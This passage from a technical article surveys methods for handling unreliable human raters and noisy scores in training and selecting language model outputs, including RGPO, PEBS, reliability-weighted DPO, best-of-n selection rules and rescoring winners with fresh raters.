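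The estimated labels also turn many more pairs into ties, 29% instead of 12% on MultiPref and 32% instead of 12% on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, that leaves 19% fewer pairs for training. The smaller dataset explains why training time per epoch also fell by 19%, though the researchers count this as an efficiency gain from cleaner data. Simply dropping labels whose raters had said they were unsure or guessing raised the Arena-Hard result to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain. The study doesn't compare RGPO with a filter that drops the pairs with the closest votes, so it's unclear how much the reliability model itself contributes.

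The reliability estimates have weaknesses too. Most raters in MultiPref's long tail of scores below 0.4 labelled very few pairs, so those scores are weak evidence of their ability. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated the first label listed for each pair as coming from one rater, the second from another, and so on. These six invented raters differ in estimated reliability, but that could reflect how the dataset's creators ordered the labels.

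### PEBS: a slope and an offset for each rater

Recalibration starts from the idea that two raters can agree about quality and still use the scale differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, published in June, fits a straight line for each rater that converts a shared reward model's prediction, r, into the score that rater would give:

score = slope × r + offset + noise

The slope corresponds to the rater's discrimination and the offset to their leniency. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) pulls each one towards the average of all the raters:

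shrunk estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The formula has the same form as reliability because ω is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between raters.

On PRISM, where scores run from 0 to 100, τ² is 115.7 for the offsets, and the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5. Suppose a rater has scored ten outputs, and their offset comes out 20 points above the average. If the developer measures r from the rater's own average, V = 23.5² / 10 = 55.2, so

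ω = 115.7 / (115.7 + 55.2) = 0.68

PEBS therefore treats the rater as 13.5 points more lenient than average. After 50 ratings, ω would be 0.91 and the correction would be 18.3 points. Estimating slopes takes more data, since ten ratings give an ω of only 0.32 when τ² for the slopes is 26.2 and this rater's values of r have a variance of 1.

Raj tested how well the lines predicted held-out scores from 1,394 people. The typical error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines and no shrinkage, and 23.3 with PEBS, which is 8.58% lower than with the single line. When the held-out scores came from conversations not used in the fit, PEBS's error was 5.88% lower than the single line's.

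Most of that gain comes from the raters' offsets and doesn't depend on the reward model. Shrinking only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46%, and this reduction remains when the reward model's predictions are scrambled, because it is enough to know that a rater tends to give high scores. Adding the slopes reduces the error by only about one more percentage point.

The reward model identified the output that a rater preferred 68.34% of the time both with and without PEBS, because a line with a positive slope can't change which of two outputs has the higher score. A developer gains little from PEBS when each rater compares both outputs, because the rater's leniency already cancels out. PEBS is more useful when a pipeline pools absolute scores from different raters.

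Raj also used PEBS-corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on the relabelled pairs with DPO. This raised accuracy on pairs from new users by 12.9 points for Mistral-7B. But the correction can't change the winner of a pair that one rater judged, so the gain may come from the relabelling itself rather than the correction.

PEBS did worse than the single line when each rater had about three ratings, but better from five onwards. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per rater to beat the single line. Even with the full data, PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of the raters. Shrinkage also makes someone with unusual standards and few ratings look more like the average rater than they are, and Raj recommends checking whether this happens mostly to people from under-represented groups.

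The method also failed badly in one test with some Llama models. Because HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, this test treated five attributes of an output, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B, which has a similar architecture to Llama-3-8B. In the two failures, the reward models' predictions hardly varied between outputs, which may have made the fitted lines unstable. The problem doesn't affect all Llama models, since PEBS worked on PRISM with a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B.

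### Recalibration can make selection worse

To put existing scores on a common scale, a developer would subtract the rater's offset from each score and divide the result by the rater's slope. Subtracting the offset solves the leniency problem. In the earlier example with a lenient and a careful rater, it raises the average quality of the top 5% of outputs from 1.71 to 1.84, the same as with two careful raters. The correction leaves the erratic rater's scores unchanged, because that rater has an offset of 0 and a slope of 1.

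Dividing scores by a rater's slope can lower the quality of the top-scoring outputs. The barely discriminating rater has a slope of 0.2, so the division multiplies the noise by five, from 0.5 to 2.5. In a pool shared with the careful rater, this raises the share of the top 5% scored by the barely discriminating rater from about 3% to 99%, and lowers the average quality of the top 5% from 1.57 to 0.68. Shrinking the slope estimate helps only if the rater has few ratings, because with many ratings it stays close to 0.2. A developer who selects on individual scores should therefore correct the offsets first, and divide by the slopes only if a later step discounts the extra noise.

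### Reliability-weighted DPO: a weight for each comparison

RGPO needs several labels per pair and PEBS needs rater identifiers, and many preference datasets have neither. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues published a version of DPO that uses one label per comparison to estimate a separate weight, w, for each. The weight works like the rater parameter η in Crowd-BT but applies to one comparison instead of one rater. A label counts fully at w = 1, has no effect at 0.5 and counts in reverse at 0.

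With so many weights, training could discount any label that conflicts with the model's preferences, so a penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the conflict is clear. Training starts with ordinary DPO. The algorithm then measures how strongly the model's preference conflicts with each label, relative to the typical spread of the model's preferences. In the language model experiments, a label's weight starts to fall when the conflict exceeds 0.85 standard deviations. On the first pass, a conflict of two standard deviations gives a weight of 0.66. Training continues with the new weights, and the algorithm keeps alternating between reweighting and training.

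No method can reliably tell from a single label whether a rater's choice between two close outputs was reversed. Suppose half of the labels are reversed. Even if the developer knows the true gap between the two outputs, the best possible test for a reversed label is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^gap), which is 12% for a gap of 2 and 38% for a gap of 0.5.

The researchers tested the method on the same 19,852 comparisons on which random label flips had made ordinary DPO perform worse. The table gives win rates against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. PLC-DPO is another recent method that corrects individual labels.

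| Labels flipped | DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

The win rate doesn't fall as the labels get worse, which is surprising because the method found only about 30% of the flipped labels and also reduced the weight of 11 to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did equally well while spreading its corrections evenly over flipped and correct labels, so finding the mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Both methods may work partly by keeping the model from fitting any label too closely, since they also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped.

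In simulations where only clear-cut comparisons had flipped labels, the method found 95% of the flips, and 91% of the labels it flagged were wrong. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, it hardly helped, and the fitted preferences were on average 32° from the true ones, compared with 34° for ordinary DPO. The weights come from the model's own preferences, so if the model learns a bias that many raters share during the first round of training, the method can reduce the weight of the labels that would have corrected it. The method can also reduce the weight of sincere minority preferences, because a label that goes against the general pattern looks just like a mistake.

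### Choosing between the options

| Option | Data needed | Failing it addresses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weights | Several scores per output, and each rater's total noise | Rater noise | Gives too much weight to raters whose errors are consistent or shared |
| Rater weights in the reward model's loss | Rater identifiers and a measure of reliability | Noise that differs between raters | Reduces the influence of sincere dissenters |
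| RGPO | Several labels per pair and rater identifiers | Wrong majority labels and contested pairs | Discards many pairs; unstable estimates for raters with few labels |
| PEBS | Rater identifiers, at least five scores per rater and a reward model | Leniency and differences in scale use | Leaves noise in place; misjudges unusual raters with little data |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | One label per comparison | Individual wrong labels | Treats unpopular preferences as mistakes and can reinforce shared bias |

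A developer can combine these options, for example by subtracting each rater's leniency and then weighting the raters by inverse variance. If a pipeline has one very good rater and several poor ones, using only the good rater is simpler and works almost as well. When rater identifiers are missing, collecting them for future data will probably help more than finding a better way to correct the old data.

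### What developers disclose

Published accounts of how companies handle unreliable raters mostly describe choosing, training or removing people, rather than weighting their ratings. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists retraining annotators and filtering out poor data as the common responses to low-quality labels. According to Coyne's survey of well-known RLHF papers, OpenAI screened candidates for InstructGPT partly with a test on sensitive prompts and a score for the quality of answers they wrote. Anthropic's 2022 team chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. The team hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

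The survey does include one research system that weights each person's labels. Jury learning, from 2022, models every annotator separately and lets the developer choose which people or groups determine the result, and in what proportions. The weights are based on whom the developer wants represented, not on how reliable each annotator is.

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more detailed recent accounts of a production system. It describes 15 generations of the models behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators choose the more engaging of two responses, and their choices train a Bradley-Terry reward model. The published loss has no term for the annotator, so a careful person's choice counts as much as a careless one's.

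Meta gives annotators' preferences more weight than signals from users' behaviour, using the preferences as the main reward because the signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried five user signals but kept only two, whether a user continues the conversation and whether they give a thumbs up, and used them only to select examples for fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues also filter out pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to rely on those features.

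Companies publish little about this part of their work, so these accounts don't rule out that some companies weight raters. Bommasani et al. (2025), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that most or all developers were persistently opaque about data labour. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell to 40 out of 100 in the following year's index.

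Rater weights are worth disclosing because they affect whose judgment a model reflects. Coyne warns that a developer can seem to hand responsibility to its raters while keeping most of the control.

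## Choosing outputs when some scores are less reliable than others

Subtracting each rater's leniency doesn't narrow the spread of an erratic rater's scores, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring outputs will still keep mostly those the erratic rater scored. To prevent this, the developer has to change the selection rule. In the first two-rater example, a careful rater (σ = 0.5) and an erratic one (σ = 2) each scored half of the outputs. The top 5% by raw score had an average quality of 0.88, and the erratic rater had scored about 95% of them.

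### Ranking by expected quality

The alternative is to rank outputs by expected quality, which for these two raters is the score multiplied by the rater's reliability (0.8 for the careful rater and 0.2 for the erratic one). The multiplication changes how widely each rater's values spread:

careful: 0.8 × 1.118 = 0.894

erratic: 0.2 × 2.236 = 0.447

The cut-off for the top 5% is the expected quality t that satisfies

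½ × P(Z > t / 0.894) + ½ × P(Z > t / 0.447) = 0.05

which gives t ≈ 1.17. That is 1.31 standard deviations above the mean for the careful rater and 2.61 for the erratic one, so the developer keeps 9.55% of the careful rater's outputs and 0.45% of the erratic rater's. The shares have swapped, and about 95% of the kept outputs now come from the careful rater. The swap is exact at any cut-off when two raters differ only in noise, because multiplying by reliability inverts the ratio of their spreads.

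The kept outputs have an average quality of

careful: 0.894 × 0.1697 / 0.0955 = 1.59

erratic: 0.447 × 0.01307 / 0.004464 = 1.31

and 1.58 overall, compared with 0.88 for raw scores and 1.84 if the careful rater had scored everything. The gap between 1.59 and 1.31 is not a sign of unfair treatment. Both raters' outputs faced the same cut-off, but more of the careful rater's were far above it. Arbuzov makes the same point about admissions, where the average ability of those admitted can differ between groups without any bias.

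### What the developer has to know

The calculation needs each rater's leniency, discrimination and noise, as well as the mean and variance of quality. Anchors supply the first three. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of a rater's scores gives the variance of quality. For the careful rater, this is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. If a rater's discrimination isn't 1, the developer recalibrates the score before multiplying by the reliability. For the barely discriminating rater, dividing by 0.2 and multiplying by 0.14 turns a score of 1 into an expected quality of 0.69. Division alone had lowered the average quality of the top 5% to 0.68, and the multiplication raises it back to 1.57.

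The variance has to describe the outputs being compared, because both reliabilities fall when those outputs are close in quality. The scores should also shrink towards the right average. A rater who receives mostly hard prompts needs a separate average for those prompts, or the formula will attribute the high scores of good outputs to luck.

*Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) studies a version in which the decision maker knows how noisy each score is (σ) but has to estimate the distribution of quality from the scores. Whatever that distribution is, estimating it improves the selection only when some scores are noisier than others.

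Underestimating the erratic rater's σ lowers the quality of the chosen outputs more than overestimating it. If the developer believes that σ is 1, perhaps because hidden repeats missed the lasting errors, the average quality of the top 5% falls from 1.58 to 1.22. If the developer believes that σ is 4, average quality falls only to 1.57, because the rule then ignores the erratic rater and there are plenty of careful scores to choose from.

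### Good outputs that the rule leaves behind

Ranking by expected quality puts good outputs at a disadvantage when the erratic rater scores them. An output needs a score of 1.46 from the careful rater to reach the cut-off, but 5.85 from the erratic one. An excellent output (q = 2) passes 86% of the time with the careful rater and 3% with the erratic one. When outputs were ranked by raw score, the chances were 3% with the careful rater and 32% with the erratic one.

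This may be acceptable if only the average quality of the training data matters, but a developer looking for exceptional outputs might prefer another rule. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) considers ranking items by the probability that each is truly in the top group, and notes that when noise levels differ, the best items to select can depend on the aim. An output at the cut-off of 1.17 has a 14% chance of truly being in the top 5% if the careful rater scored it, and a 30% chance if the erratic rater did, because the erratic rater's score leaves its quality less certain.

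Ranking the example pool by that probability raises the erratic rater's share of the kept outputs from 5% to 22%. The average quality of the kept outputs falls to 1.54, and the share that truly belong to the top 5% rises by about one percentage point, to 45%. Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, developed a related method that maximises the expected overlap between the reported and true top lists at every list length. It penalises noisy items less than the usual Bayesian rankings do. For the two raters here, choosing between these rules matters far less than not using raw scores.

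### Rules that need less information

A developer who doesn't know σ can keep the same proportion of each rater's outputs, as Emelianov and colleagues did with groups of students. This also removes the effect of leniency. A developer who knows only which rater is noisier can instead ignore that rater. The table compares these rules for the top 5% when the careful rater scores half of the outputs and when they score only a tenth.

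| Rule | What the developer must know | Average quality, half scored carefully | Average quality, a tenth scored carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | Nothing | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Top 5% of each rater's outputs | Who scored each output | 1.38 | 1.01 |
| Careful rater's outputs only | Which rater is noisier | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| Highest chance of being in the true top 5% | Each rater's parameters and the distribution of quality | 1.54 | 1.06 |
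| Highest expected quality | Each rater's parameters and the distribution of quality | 1.58 | 1.10 |

In the first pool, ignoring the erratic rater works almost as well as the full calculation. In the second, it works worse than using raw scores, because the developer has to keep half of the outputs the careful rater scored.

Another common rule subtracts a penalty for noise and picks the output with the highest score − c × σ, for some constant c. With two noise levels, a suitable c selects the same outputs as ranking by expected quality at a given cut-off, but the right c rises as selection gets stricter, from 1.3 for the top 20% to 2.9 for the top 5% and 4.6 for the top 1%. With three or more noise levels, there may be no single c that works, because the penalty is proportional to σ while the score an output needs is proportional to 1 + σ².

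In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) prove how badly both simple rules can fail. In their setting, a decision maker picks one of n options whose hidden values are non-negative and drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Each option has an unbiased score with normal noise, and the decision maker knows the noise's standard deviation, σ, for each score.

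The proof for the highest-score rule uses a case where about 6 × ln(n) of the n scores are very noisy and the rest are exact. Suppose there are 1,000 outputs, each worth 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise nothing. About 41 scores are very noisy, and one of them is almost always the highest. The output chosen by the highest-score rule is then worth at most 4 on average, while the output with the best exact score is worth about 617 on average. With more outputs, the ratio between these averages can grow without limit.

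The penalty rule can also fail by an unlimited factor, even if the decision maker chooses c after seeing all the scores. The proof uses one exact score, a small group of slightly noisy scores and a large group of very noisy ones. With a small c, the rule picks a very noisy score, and with a large c, it avoids the slightly noisy group, which contains the best choice. But the slightly noisy group has n^(1/5626) members, so n must exceed 10^1693 for it to contain two outputs. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee for the penalty rule but doesn't show that the rule fails at realistic sizes.

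The proposed alternative is to choose a random fraction between 0 and 1, keep that fraction of the options with the least noise, and pick the one with the highest score. The fraction is random because the decision maker doesn't know the distribution and so can't tell how much noise is too much. The rule uses only the order of the noise levels, so a developer who can rank raters by noise doesn't need to estimate each rater's noise level, σ.

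The guarantee has a condition. At least a share c of the options (a different c from the penalty's) must have noise no greater than

(expected best of c × n options) / (5 × √(2 × ln n))

The option the rule chooses then has, on average, at least c²/20 of the expected value of the best option. For distributions with fairly thin upper tails, a second version of the rule needs only n^c options with low noise and guarantees at least c²/576 of that expected value.

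These guarantees are weak at practical sizes. Suppose 100 outputs have exponentially distributed quality with mean 1, and c is one half. The condition requires half of the scores to have σ of at most 0.30, which excludes the careful rater. The guaranteed average is then 5.19 / 80 = 0.065, whereas picking an output at random would average 1. The rule may do much better than its guarantee, but the table's second pool shows that discarding noisy scores can be a mistake. A developer with enough anchors to estimate σ should choose by expected quality instead.

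### Best-of-n with one flawed reward model

Two recent methods also distrust high scores, but they address the errors in a single reward model that best-of-n exploits as n grows.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar outputs. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary outputs. When the small network reproduces the features of a new output poorly, that output is probably unlike the ones it learned from, and the reward model's score for it is less trustworthy. The selection then uses

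penalised score = reward − λ × prediction error

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 outputs per problem. The network had trained only on outputs for GSM8K's school mathematics problems, so MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) tested whether the penalty also works on unfamiliar prompts.

| Test | Reward model alone, at its best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | With the penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
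|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests. But on the two less familiar ones, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar output worked better still. Using the reward model seems to have made the choices worse there, in which case a developer should replace it rather than correct it. Part of the penalty's gain may come from formatting. In one example, the output that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a long wrong answer without the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

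The penalty depends on the output, not on who rated the training data. It might lower the reward for a kind of output that few raters had seen, but it doesn't adjust for an erratic rater's scores on a familiar kind of output.

The second method, HedgeTune, aims to stop widening the search before it does harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) start by converting each reward into a percentile, u, between 0 and 1. The percentile of the highest-scoring of n outputs has density n × u^(n−1), which shifts towards 1 as n grows. If the developer knows the true quality of a sample of outputs at each percentile, they can use this density to calculate the expected quality of the chosen output for any n.

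For example, suppose true quality equals the reward percentile u up to the 90th percentile, then falls linearly to 0 at the top. Expected quality is 0.45 with one output, peaks at 0.62 with four outputs, and drops to 0.43 with sixteen. HedgeTune finds this peak and sets n to match. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks outputs at random with probabilities that rise with their rewards. In a test with artificial errors in the top 5% of 60,000 outputs, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards.

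The researchers also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, whose scores they treated as the truth, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels. When true reward rose and then fell as n grew, stopping at the right n or softening the selection avoided the loss. It was best not to select at all when the small model always disagreed with the larger one. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) likewise found that softer selection helps most when the reward model is poor.

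None of these experiments compares raters, and the label flips affected the whole dataset equally. Stopping early is a poor remedy for the erratic rater in the two-rater pool, where stricter selection still raised average quality, though slowly. Finding the best n may also be harder in such a pool. Under the theorem behind HedgeTune, expected quality has at most one turning point as n grows, but this is certain only if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. The two-rater pool doesn't meet that condition, because expected quality rises to 0.86 at a raw score of 2.2, falls to 0.80 at 3.4 as the erratic rater comes to account for most of the scores, and then rises again.

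### Selecting again and again

Noise can also accumulate when a pipeline selects repeatedly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tested this with models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model writes four new versions, and an automatic checker acts as the rater, scoring them on a small fixed set of problems. Most of the noise comes from the small number of problems. Under greedy acceptance, the best new version replaces the current one if it scores higher.

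The researchers planned the main study in advance and scored the results on 600 held-out problems. When the loop used 16 problems for selection, the final version's score on those problems exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 problems, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, a task of classifying customers' messages, selection scores in the 16-problem loops rose by an average of 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

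Using more problems improved the final version on TREC, a question-classification task, but brought no clear improvement on GSM8K. Going from 16 to 256 problems on TREC raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 14.0 to 20.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

The study then compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. One required a statistically significant improvement. The second chose a version on half of the problems and confirmed it on the other half. The third used expected quality, with a prior distribution estimated from pilot runs. None beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 problems, the expected-quality rule ended 2.1 points below it on average and the confirmation rule 1.6 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. The significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC.

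This is consistent with the two-rater calculation, because the versions in a round all face the same problems, so their scores are about equally noisy and shrinking them doesn't change their order. Shrinking can only affect whether the winner is accepted, and a stricter rule misses some real improvements. Greedy acceptance may also be somewhat cautious already, because a version that won partly by luck has an inflated score that later versions must beat. The loops changed only instructions, so the result may not carry over to loops that train a model's weights.

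Existing tools for improving prompts show the same inflation. With 16 validation problems, a tool called GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, also with 16 problems, it reported a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2.

### Rescoring winners with fresh raters

A score used to pick the winning output can't also fairly measure how good that output is. In the self-improvement study, scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused problems took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and detecting improvements of a few points would take several hundred problems.

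The same principle applies to judge models. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) considers a developer who has several independent scores from a judge for every output. If the developer uses all of them to choose a winner, no calculation from those scores alone is guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate of the average score the judge would give the winner, but one fresh score of the winner provides one. The estimate still includes any lasting bias in the judge.

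Rescoring can also improve the selection if it covers more outputs than the developer will keep. If the developer rescores only the top 5% and keeps them all, their average quality stays at 0.88 and only the estimate improves. If a careful rater rescores the top 10% by raw score and the developer keeps the better half, average quality rises to about 1.60.

The developer should combine the old and the new score according to their noise. For two unbiased raters with a = 1,

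expected quality = (s₁/σ₁² + s₂/σ₂²) / (1/Var(q) + 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the erratic rater gives an output a 6, its estimated quality is 1.2. If a careful rater then scores the same output 0.5, the estimate falls to (1.5 + 2) / 5.25 = 0.67.

Rescoring is most useful where the first score was unreliable but promising. If the careful rater rescores the top-scoring fifth of the erratic rater's outputs, which is 10% of all outputs, and the developer then ranks everything by expected quality, the average quality of the top 5% rises from 1.58 to about 1.77. That is close to the 1.84 expected if the careful rater scored everything. Rescoring also recovers many of the good outputs that the first rule missed. An excellent output (q = 2) scored by the erratic rater now has a 52% chance of being rescored, though this means 48% of such outputs are still missed.

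Once the developer uses the fresh scores to choose outputs, those scores overstate the quality of the new winners too, so estimating the final set's quality accurately requires another round of scoring. Rescoring also can't correct a bias that the fresh raters share with the first rater, so their independence matters as much here as in an audit.

In simulations of randomised experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that setting data aside to evaluate the winner nearly eliminated the overstatement of its performance but left less data for choosing it. When one option was clearly ahead, the overstatement was already small, and correcting it usually made the estimate less accurate. A fresh score for the selected output is therefore most useful when the competing outputs are close in quality, as they often are in best-of-n.
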